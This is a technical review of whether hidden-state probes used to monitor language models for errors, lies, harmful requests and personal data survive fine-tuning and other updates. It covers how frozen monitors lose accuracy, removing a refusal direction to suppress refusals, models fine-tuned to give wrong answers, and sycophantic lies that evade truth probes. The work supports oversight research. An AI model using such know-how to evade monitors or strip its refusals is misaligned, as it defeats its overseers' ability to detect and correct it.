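Du and colleagues found a different result for refusal. They computed a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Llama's base direction had very low similarity to those of both tuned versions. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction from its hidden states cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction instead cut them only to 95%.

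A likely reason is that the base model refused just 21% of the harmful prompts, so post-training had to create most of the behaviour, while a truth direction can draw on facts the model learned in pretraining. But the contrast is less clear than the paper suggests. For Llama, the researchers took the refusal direction from different tokens in the base and tuned versions, which alone could lower the similarity. For the small Qwen 1.5 model, they used the same token in both versions, and removing the base model's direction cut the tuned model's refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing its own direction.

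Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why tuned models are more confident. These units in the last layer scale all the logits up or down with little effect on their order, much like a temperature. The researchers picked ten in each model and found that base and tuned versions shared eight to ten of them, with nearly identical weights. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

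That conclusion goes a little too far, because the comparison covers only the weights. A neuron with unchanged weights can still produce a stronger output if its input from earlier layers changes. Ruling this out would require measuring how active the neurons are in each model. The result does rule out the simple explanation that post-training replaces the neurons that control confidence.

### An older result from Llama 2

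The idea that a truth probe survives fine-tuning has appeared in earlier work. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with data from 41 datasets, to find a single hyperplane that worked on tasks the probe had never seen. A hyperplane is the boundary between the hidden states that a linear probe classifies as true and those it classifies as false.

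The variety of a probe's training data mattered far more than the amount. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on those eight to about 70%, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model and applied the old probes unchanged. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for a probe fitted by logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for one based on the difference of means. Some improvement was to be expected, because the fine-tuning had trained the model to judge whether answers were correct, using the same data as the probes. Fine-tuning on medical notes or customer emails doesn't include that training, so the result is not strong evidence that domain fine-tuning makes errors easier to detect.

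### Negated statements

Du and colleagues tested six topics, none of which consisted of negated statements. This matters because a direction can separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in China" based only on whether the city and country belong together. Such a direction would misclassify "Paris is not in China" as false.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with statements about cities. A probe trained on plain statements was applied to negated ones, and compared with a new probe trained on negated statements and with the model's own true-or-false answers. Converted to AUROC, the results were:

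| | New probe | Probe from plain statements | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, SFT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the probe trained on plain statements usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A new probe separated the two perfectly, so the hidden states did encode the difference, but along another direction. After SFT, the two directions were much better aligned, and the models' answers improved. Post-training can therefore change what a truth direction measures even when its accuracy on plain statements stays the same.

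Laubrock also moved probes between base and final models without refitting them, mostly on a different task, telling human texts from AI-written ones. Probes that read the text's tokens lost little, but those that read the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, lost more in later layers. For judgments of truth and of fake reviews, separation between the classes fell by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 standard deviations in the upper third of the network. That would lower an AUROC of 0.94 to between 0.77 and 0.88.

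This fits the results of Du and colleagues, who probed the hidden state at the end of each statement, at layer 12 or 13 of 32. A developer who uses the same position and layers has some reason to expect a probe trained before post-training to keep working afterward, at least on simple factual statements. There is much less reason to expect this near the output, where post-training makes larger changes.

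### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026) went further and trained models to make mistakes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* describes two LoRA versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" version was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the hidden states of the two versions.

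Before fine-tuning, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84. After fine-tuning, it was 1.00 for all five models. In four of them, the score reached its maximum within the first three layers.

The two figures come from different tasks, though. Before fine-tuning, a single model processed both the right and the wrong answers, so the probe had to rely on the answers themselves. After fine-tuning, each kind of answer came from its own version of the model, so the probe could reach a perfect score just by identifying which version had produced the hidden state.

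As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more LoRA versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe told these two apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer on. A probe could probably separate any two fine-tuned versions this well, so a near-perfect score is not evidence that it detects dishonesty.

The paper argues that the trace of fine-tuning and the honesty signal are largely separate, because their directions have an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But each fine-tuning run can leave a different trace, so the direction that separates the two random versions need not resemble the one that separates the honest version from the dishonest one, even if both reflect only fine-tuning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

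The transfer results also look more like a trace of fine-tuning. The probe still had an AUROC above 0.99 in four models on exam questions from other subjects, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of the original questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording. This is hard to reconcile with the probe's success on the exam questions, whose wording differs even more. Zolfaghari also reports that the rewording test used adapters from a possibly different LoRA set-up, after the original computing environment was lost. If the probe came from the old adapters, it could have failed on the new ones regardless of the wording.

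A cleaner test would give both right and wrong answers to the model trained on wrong answers, and check whether a probe separates them better than in the original model. The trace of fine-tuning would then be the same for right and wrong answers.

### How much depends on the task and the prompt

Even within one model, a truth direction works only on a limited range of statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and report mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to zero between layers 4 and 10, meaning that it scored false statements above true ones in nearly every pair. It recovered only in the middle layers.

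Around layer 12, the general truth direction and a second direction that reverses under negation each accounted for about a third of the truth-related variation. Du and colleagues took their direction from that same layer of Llama, so it may be a mixture of the two, which a test without negated statements could not reveal.

Probes did worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. On these lists, a probe trained on lists of the same length had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities had 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The researchers didn't check whether the models could judge these statements, so in some cases there may have been no signal. Either way, a direction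 computed from simple facts would probably be little help in finding errors in a long mathematical solution.

Changing the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a plain fact, the truth direction in the early and middle layers was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. The question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation equations did poorly on simple facts without it but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with it. Rewriting the system prompt could therefore make a truth probe fail even if the model gets no further training.

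Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that post-training makes truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. They asked models science and maths questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a sycophantic lie when the model abandoned its first answer for the user's. Probes trained on statements of fact, logic, definition and fiction detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama base models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the model with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 8 billion.

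A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together detected the sycophantic lies well in the chat models, so the signal was still there. Post-training had moved the representations of these lies away from those of ordinary falsehoods. A developer who tested a truth probe only on simple facts would miss this change.

### Statements are not mistakes

The most important limitation of these results is that most of the experiments classify statements or answers that a researcher supplied, whereas an error monitor has to flag wrong answers that the model itself gave. The model gave those answers because it assigned them a high probability, and a truth direction may fail in such cases.

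Suppose a model has stored the right country for 90 cities and a wrong one for 10, and its truth direction perfectly reflects what it has stored. A researcher tests a probe based on that direction on one true and one false statement about each city. The probe classifies all 180 statements about the first 90 cities correctly. If none of the false statements about the other 10 cities names the stored country, the probe classifies all 20 statements about them as false. Half of those classifications are correct, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The researcher then asks the model where each city is. The model answers from what it has stored, so 10 answers are wrong, but the probe classifies all 100 as true. It catches no errors, and its AUROC is 0.5.

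Laubrock's results suggest that this problem occurs in real models, although they are rarely so certain and their hidden states may show some uncertainty about a wrong answer. On statements about diverse facts, where the models lacked some of the knowledge, a probe on the OLMo 2 base model had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the model's own true-or-false answers. The probe could add little because the answers already reflected most of what the model knew. The large gap on negated statements arose because the model knew the facts but combined them badly with the word "not".

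The source of the wrong answers also matters. Liu and colleagues took many of theirs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or from the wrong options of multiple-choice questions. A smaller model may represent such answers as implausible but not do the same for the errors it is most likely to make itself. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting probes to models' own graded answers, and fine-tuning did not reliably improve those probes.

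## What hidden states reveal beyond the model's own confidence

A probe can rank a model's mistakes well and still be redundant if it flags only the errors that a confidence threshold would catch. A developer can read the probability of an answer with almost no extra computation. Many studies test the probe alone, so they don't establish whether it improves on this simpler method. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), for example, tested a probe on Qwen3 4B's hidden state at the end of a programming task, before the model had written anything. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. The paper showed that prompt length did not explain this result, but did not test whether the model's confidence did.

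### Removing what confidence explains

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) directly tests whether a probe of hidden states is redundant with the model's confidence, using the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) at each position in Wikipedia text. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.6 at two positions. The text continues with that token at the first position, for a loss of 0.51, and with a token the model gave a probability of 0.05 at the second, for a loss of 3.0. Top-token probability is the same at both positions, so a probe that scores the second one higher adds information.

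Carmichael trained a linear probe on each model to predict whether the loss would be higher than top-token probability and the size of the hidden state (the length of the vector) would suggest. The test is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the probe's score s follows the loss ℓ once the part of each that the controls explain is gone. It uses ranks instead of raw values. With a single control u, such as the model's uncertainty about its top token, the formula is

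$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot u}=\frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{su}\,\rho_{\ell u}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{su}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell u}^2)}}$$

If the probe's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the loss and 0.70 with the model's uncertainty, and uncertainty correlates at 0.80 with the loss, the partial correlation between the probe and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is only 0.09. The probe would be predicting the loss almost entirely by tracking uncertainty.

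Across 14 models, the two controls also removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation for real probes, with a range from 44% to 76%. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and top-token probability accounted for the whole drop.

Carmichael then added a third control, a small neural network that predicts the loss from the last layer's hidden state. If the probe still correlates with the loss after this control, the middle layer seems to hold information that the output does not. For GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained.

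That conclusion depends on how good the last-layer predictor is. The last hidden state determines the model's whole output distribution, including its entropy, so an ideal predictor would capture everything that entropy captures. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the predictor left a correlation of 0.137, but adding entropy to the first two controls left 0.103, so the predictor evidently missed information available in the output. Carmichael counts a signal as lost below 0.15 under the standard controls, so a developer who already monitors token entropy may gain little from a probe on this model.

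### A signal that formed and disappeared

Carmichael also followed the signal through pretraining in Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout their training. The 1B and 1.4B models have hidden states of the same size, but the first has 16 layers and the second 24. The table gives the partial correlation after the first two controls, along with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and falls as predictions improve:

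| Training step | 1B, signal | 1B, perplexity | 1.4B, signal | 1.4B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

The larger model ended with better predictions but lost most of its signal. After the last-layer control, only 0.003 remained, compared with 0.120 for the 1B model. So a model can improve while its hidden states become less informative about its losses.

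The values fluctuated between checkpoints. At step 64,000 the 1.4B model was back at 0.214, within the range of the healthy Pythia models, and the 1B model had earlier dipped to 0.134 and recovered. Comparing only two checkpoints could therefore have shown a loss, a recovery or no change.

Two other Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads also ended near 0.10, while the remaining six ended between 0.21 and 0.38. The paper's title attributes the difference to architecture, but its results show that training also matters. Mistral 7B scored 0.313 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093, despite having the same hidden size and the same number of layers and heads.

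At three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.263, almost three times Llama 3.2's 0.091. Across seven probes per model, each trained from a different random start, the two models' score ranges did not overlap. The two families differ in both architecture and training, so either or both could have caused the gap. Still, the choice of starting model may matter a great deal to someone about to fine-tune one.

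### Instruction tuning and medical questions

Instruction tuning changed the signal much less than the choice of model did:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 |

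The only large change is a rise in the smallest model's score, which is sensitive to how much data the probe was trained on. The base version scored about 0.15 with less data and 0.248 with more. For the 14B base model, the seven probes' scores clustered near 0.185 and 0.251, so a change of 0.023 means little. General instruction tuning did not remove the signal from these models. Carmichael trained a new probe on each version and did not test fine-tuning on a specialist field.

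These results are also about per-token loss, not whether an answer is correct. If a Wikipedia sentence gives June as the month of a concert and the model assigned most of its probability to May, the loss on "June" is high, but the model has made no factual claim. Conversely, a model that confidently repeats a common misconception has a low loss on text that contains it.

The most relevant test on real answers used 1,000 medical exam questions from MedQA. Carmichael took the probes trained on Wikipedia text, averaged their scores over each answer, and flagged the 20% that looked most suspect. A second monitor flagged the 20% with the lowest confidence. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, the wrong answers that only the probe flagged made up 13.4% of all wrong answers. The share was 11.2% for Mistral 7B and 4.1% for Phi-3 Mini.

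The medical result gives no good evidence that the probe added anything, because random flags would have done about as well. Qwen got about 400 of the 1,000 questions wrong. If all 200 confidence flags had marked errors, 200 errors would have remained, and flagging a random 20% of answers would have caught 40 of them, or 10% of all errors. If the confidence flags had also been random, random flagging would have caught a further 16% of all errors. The probe's 13.4% lies between the two. Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for this task but acknowledges that the results are close to the 13.0% expected from random flags in the Wikipedia test.

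### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used graded answers instead of token loss. They first built a detector from everything a developer could see without opening the model, including the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples. Then they added a linear probe's score and measured the gain. The models were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and both tasks came from cybersecurity. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue code of an attack technique or software weakness. The other was multiple choice. The AUROCs were:

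| | Output signals | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe looked far better on the codes than on multiple choice, but it added almost nothing to the output signals there, partly because they left little room for improvement. The gains are more similar as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, at 14% for both models on the codes and 16% and 24% on multiple choice.

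The code task is also a poor test of error detection, and the multiple-choice results are more informative. In the code task, an answer counted as wrong only if it contained a code that did not exist, so a real code for the wrong technique counted as correct. The same codes could also appear in both the training and test data, and a classifier given only the codes reached 0.983 for Qwen.

A weaker baseline makes a probe look more valuable. Llama often explained its choice, but the main baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline improved and the probe's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed token probabilities, stated confidence and sample agreement from the baseline, the probe's gain grew, but the combined detector got worse.

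The gains are also modest on reasoning problems. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on Qwen3 4B and 8B to predict whether a long mathematical solution would be correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only text features, such as how often the model backtracked. Both gains fell short of 0.05, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest useful gain.

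Sometimes a probe mostly detects that a question is hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs each token through the same layers four times. On logic puzzles, a probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But on a second set of puzzles, token confidence plus simple features of the question did about as well as the probe.

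To rule out question difficulty as the explanation, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 pairs. Once the model had generated several complete answers, the probe added no measurable information beyond how much those answers agreed.

Hidden states may reveal more than confidence does when the mistake is a common misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes of hidden states on TruthfulQA, but 0.44 to 0.64 for signals based on the output. On three other datasets, the probability that Qwen2 7B gave to "true" did about as well as its hidden states. It makes sense that confidence fails when a model assigns high probability to a false claim. But in earlier experiments on Llama 2, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing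 on other datasets, so the advantage may not extend to misconceptions in a specialist field.

### Probe accuracy from pretraining to reinforcement learning

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked probe accuracy on a simple memory task across many checkpoints. The model reads names paired with words, as in "lock: balance", followed by distracting text, and then has to give the word paired with one of the names. By the end of pretraining, a probe on Pythia 1.4B recovered the right word 97% of the time, up from 26% at the first checkpoint, while the model itself answered correctly only 61% of the time.

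This is the same model whose hidden states lost their signal about token loss in Carmichael's test. They became more informative about one thing and less about another, so it makes little sense to call a model easy or hard to monitor without saying what the monitor is meant to predict.

On the questions that Pythia 1.4B got wrong, the probe was right 95% of the time. The model's output may still have contained the information needed to answer them correctly, as an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose a model always gives answer A a logit of 0, and gives answer B a logit of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model answers A every time. A probe might correct every mistake, but a rule based on B's logit would too.

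One experiment compared a decoder trained on the last hidden state with another trained on the logits of the candidate words. Neither did detectably better than the other on the final model's errors. The test was weak, though, because the decoders got only 14% and 18% of those cases right, and guessing among the six words in the prompt would get 17%.

In OLMo 2 7B, most of the change after pretraining came with SFT. The model's failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. DPO and RLVR changed both only slightly. The probe's ranking of the candidate words also became more like the model's own, with the correlation rising from 0.37 to 0.67, so the more accurate probe came closer to duplicating the model's output.

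Reinforcement learning had less consistent effects. During training on code, the accuracy of newly trained probes on Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.864 to 0.792 in one analysis and showed no trend in another. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tested 13 RLVR checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on grade-school maths. The model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the AUROC of the main error probe stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. However, the errors were planted in correct solutions. The study also has no baseline from before RLVR, because the first checkpoint had already had 200 steps of it.

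Probes for the truth of statements improved during both pretraining and post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probe error for Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered it further, regardless of the number of labelled examples.

### Comparing raw probe scores before and after fine-tuning

If a developer trains a new probe on each version of a model, comparing the probes' AUROCs shows how well a linear probe can rank right answers above wrong ones at that layer and token. This is useful when the probe will run alone. A probe needs only one response, so it may be worth having even if it ranks answers no better than the agreement between ten sampled responses does.

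The comparison does not show whether the probe catches more of the errors that confidence misses. In the earlier example, the probe correlated at 0.60 with the loss but had a partial correlation of 0.09. If all three correlations in the formula were 0.50 before fine-tuning, the partial correlation was 0.33. Fine-tuning would then have raised the probe's correlation with the loss from 0.50 to 0.60 but removed most of what the probe added to confidence. If the two versions were swapped, the correlation with the loss would fall while the probe became more useful.

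A probe's AUROC can also depend on how much training data it has. When Bangera and Gupta reran their probes with about a fifth more examples, the AUROC at the same layer rose by about 0.10, more than twice the spread between checkpoints. If a fine-tuned model makes fewer mistakes, there are fewer wrong answers to train its probe on, so the AUROC may fall even if the signal is as strong as before. Training the probes for both versions of the model on the same numbers of right and wrong answers would avoid this.

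A better comparison would repeat Li and colleagues' procedure on each version of the model, with the same questions, and check whether the gain from adding hidden states grew or shrank. None of these studies did that for a model fine-tuned on a specialist field. Such a comparison would help explain Hu and colleagues' results on NQ-Open, where probes got slightly worse at detecting errors after fine-tuning while answer probability got better. The probe may have become redundant, or it may still flag errors that answer probability misses, in which case a detector using both would do better than either alone.

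## Monitors left unchanged after the model is fine-tuned

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fitted a new probe to every version of a model. A developer who fine-tunes a deployed model may well skip that step, because the old probe still produces scores and replacing it means paying somebody to grade new answers. The old probe then reads hidden states from a model it was not fitted to. Truth probes often still worked after such a change on simple statements read at a middle layer, but companies want monitors that detect other things.

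### Monitors in use

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as the model generates text. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each name, date or citation on the web and mark whether it found support. The probe scores every token, and a name's score is the highest score among its tokens.

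For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On medical questions, which were not in the training data, the probe reached 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.60. Training LoRA adapters along with the probe raised its AUROC on the factual answers to 0.90, but it still missed 28% of the invented names at a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for production.

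Model updates are a particular problem for a probe like this because it reads a layer 95% of the way through the network, and Laubrock found that post-training changes hidden states most near the output. The main probes were also trained on about 25,000 labelled responses, which few developers would want to collect again after each round of fine-tuning.

Some probes already in use detect misuse rather than mistakes. According to Shire and Kim, research at Google informed the ones used in user-facing versions of Gemini. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, testing and deploying monitors on hidden states has become more urgent, because a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models grow more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

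*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's hidden states into text. The tool helped to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Both copies learn from a single version of the model, so fine-tuning the model later could plausibly make the translations less accurate too.

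The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

### How often a frozen monitor fails

Duan ran the largest test of monitors kept unchanged through a model update, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The test covered four kinds of linear probe, which flagged harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and prompts the model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five copies of each probe on different subsets of the data.

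Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, and three of those were available only for Qwen. The other seven were three LoRA runs, the same three with the trained matrices merged into the original weights, and one QLoRA run, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantized model. This gave 2,520 tests:

| | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
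|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The 1,680 fine-tuning tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from only four main training runs on each of two models, and the five copies of each probe shared most of their training data. Merging LoRA matrices also barely changes the model, and the large drops before and after merging overlapped by 98%. The difference between fine-tuning and quantization is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the 43% failure rate may differ with other training data.

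The kind of monitor mattered a great deal. Duan's published rates for each monitor include quantization, which made up a third of the tests and caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. The fourth column below removes it, with a range where the counts don't show which monitor those 16 belonged to. The last two columns give the median loss of recall, the share of target prompts that the monitor catches, at a fixed rate of false alarms:

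| | AUROC before | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning | Recall lost at 1% false alarms | Recall lost at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | 7 points | 14 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | 10 points | 9 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 31% | 12 points | 7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | 3 points | 2 points |

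The personal-data monitor's problems may come partly from one of the LoRA runs, which taught the models to rewrite text without personal data and could have changed the features the probe reads. But the refusal monitor still mostly worked after the models were trained on refusals, so fine-tuning on the behaviour a monitor detects does not always make it fail.

The high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. If the scores for prompts with and without the target follow bell curves of equal width, a fall in AUROC from 0.983 to 0.969 lowers recall at that rate from 75% to 62%. Setting a new threshold can't restore this loss, because recall was already measured at the threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the updated model. The measured recall is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 prompts without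 the target, so 1% of them is one or two prompts.

Shire and Kim found almost the opposite pattern to Duan. AUROC barely changed across their 18 comparisons, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. They read each probe at its selected layer and mostly used updates released by model developers, while Duan pooled six layers and fine-tuned models specifically for the study. Either difference could explain why AUROC held up better in Shire and Kim's comparisons.

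They also tried to detect such failures without labels, by comparing the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts before and after the update. For example, suppose the scores initially follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the prompts. If fine-tuning moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold flags 6.4%. In a wider set of tests across layers, this kind of estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly left 90% of the rest unflagged. A rule based on two of Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

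### Has the signal moved or vanished?

To find out why the frozen probes had failed, Duan trained new ones on the updated models in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a monitor had dropped from 0.85 to 0.75, a new probe with that recovery would reach 0.848. This suggests that in the typical case the signal was still in the hidden states, but the old probe was using the wrong direction. The signal may still have been gone in some cases, because the 98% figure is a median.

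Retraining the probe helped much less in Ravulapalli and Chadha's memory task. After reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's accuracy on Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Newly trained probes reached 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these numbers don't cleanly separate a signal that moved from one that disappeared. But a developer can't assume that a new linear probe will always restore the old performance.

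### Realigning hidden states without labels

If the signal has only moved, the developer may be able to bring it back to where the old probe expects it. The method that Duan tested needs both versions of the model but no labels:

1. Collect a set of ordinary prompts, separate from those used to test the monitor.
2. Run every prompt through the old and the new model, and save the hidden state at the layer and token that the probe reads. Each prompt gives a pair of vectors.
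3. Fit a matrix A that turns the new vector of each pair into something close to the old one.
4. Multiply each hidden state of the new model by A, and give the result to the old probe.

One standard way to do the third step is ridge regression, which picks the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert A\,h_{new}(x_i)-h_{old}(x_i)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the entries of A small. It matters because the matrix has nearly 13 million entries for a model the size of Qwen2.5 7B, so without the penalty it could fit a modest set of prompts perfectly and still fail on new ones. The repaired monitor's score is

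$$s=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot A\,h_{new}(x)+b\bigr)=\sigma\bigl((A^{\top}w)\cdot h_{new}(x)+b\bigr)$$

The second form shows that the repair is equivalent to giving the probe new weights. The developer can calculate these weights once, so the monitor runs as fast as before.

Duan tried the method on 216 cases, 111 of which needed repair. The personal-data monitor accounted for 51 of these. The update had lowered its AUROC from 0.855 by 0.13–0.15, and realignment restored it to 0.853–0.861. The monitor for harmful requests reached 0.954–0.958 after realignment, compared with 0.951 before the update. These appear to be results for the best of several maps, and a developer would need labels to choose it. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the monitors much worse, so the repair depends on running the same prompts through both models.

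Shire and Kim report less success with realignment. In Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B, it closed much of the gap between a frozen probe and a retrained one, but sometimes it fell short or made the monitor worse.

Realignment also doesn't restore the threshold. Shire and Kim checked whether the false-alarm rate came back to within a factor of 1.5 of its target. The rate fell outside that range in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a monitor still has to reset its threshold.

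### Replacing hidden states with angles

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the map by changing what the probe reads. They pick a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new input x by the angle between its hidden state and that of each anchor a:

$$r_k(x)=\arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_k)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_k)\rVert}$$

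With 300 anchors, the probe's input is 300 angles instead of the several thousand entries of a hidden state. In the recommended version, h is one long vector made by concatenating the hidden states from many layers.

To test this on updates, they trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, with LoRA or QLoRA. The table gives the loss of AUROC in points across the four fine-tuned versions of each model:

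| | Ordinary probe | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The six-layer version clearly held up best. It is less clear that the angles are the reason, because on the larger model the one-layer version lost more performance than the ordinary probe every time. Most of the six-layer version's advantage may come from joining the layers. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers, which would have tested this.

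In the results above, the anchors' hidden states come from the old model. Bakker and Louizos also recomputed them with the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had only rotated all the hidden states at a layer together, the angles between them would have stayed the same and recomputing the anchors would have removed the loss entirely. The six-layer probe on the 3B model still lost between 3.2 and 6.5 points, so the change was more than a shared rotation. This may be why a repair limited to rotations can fall short.

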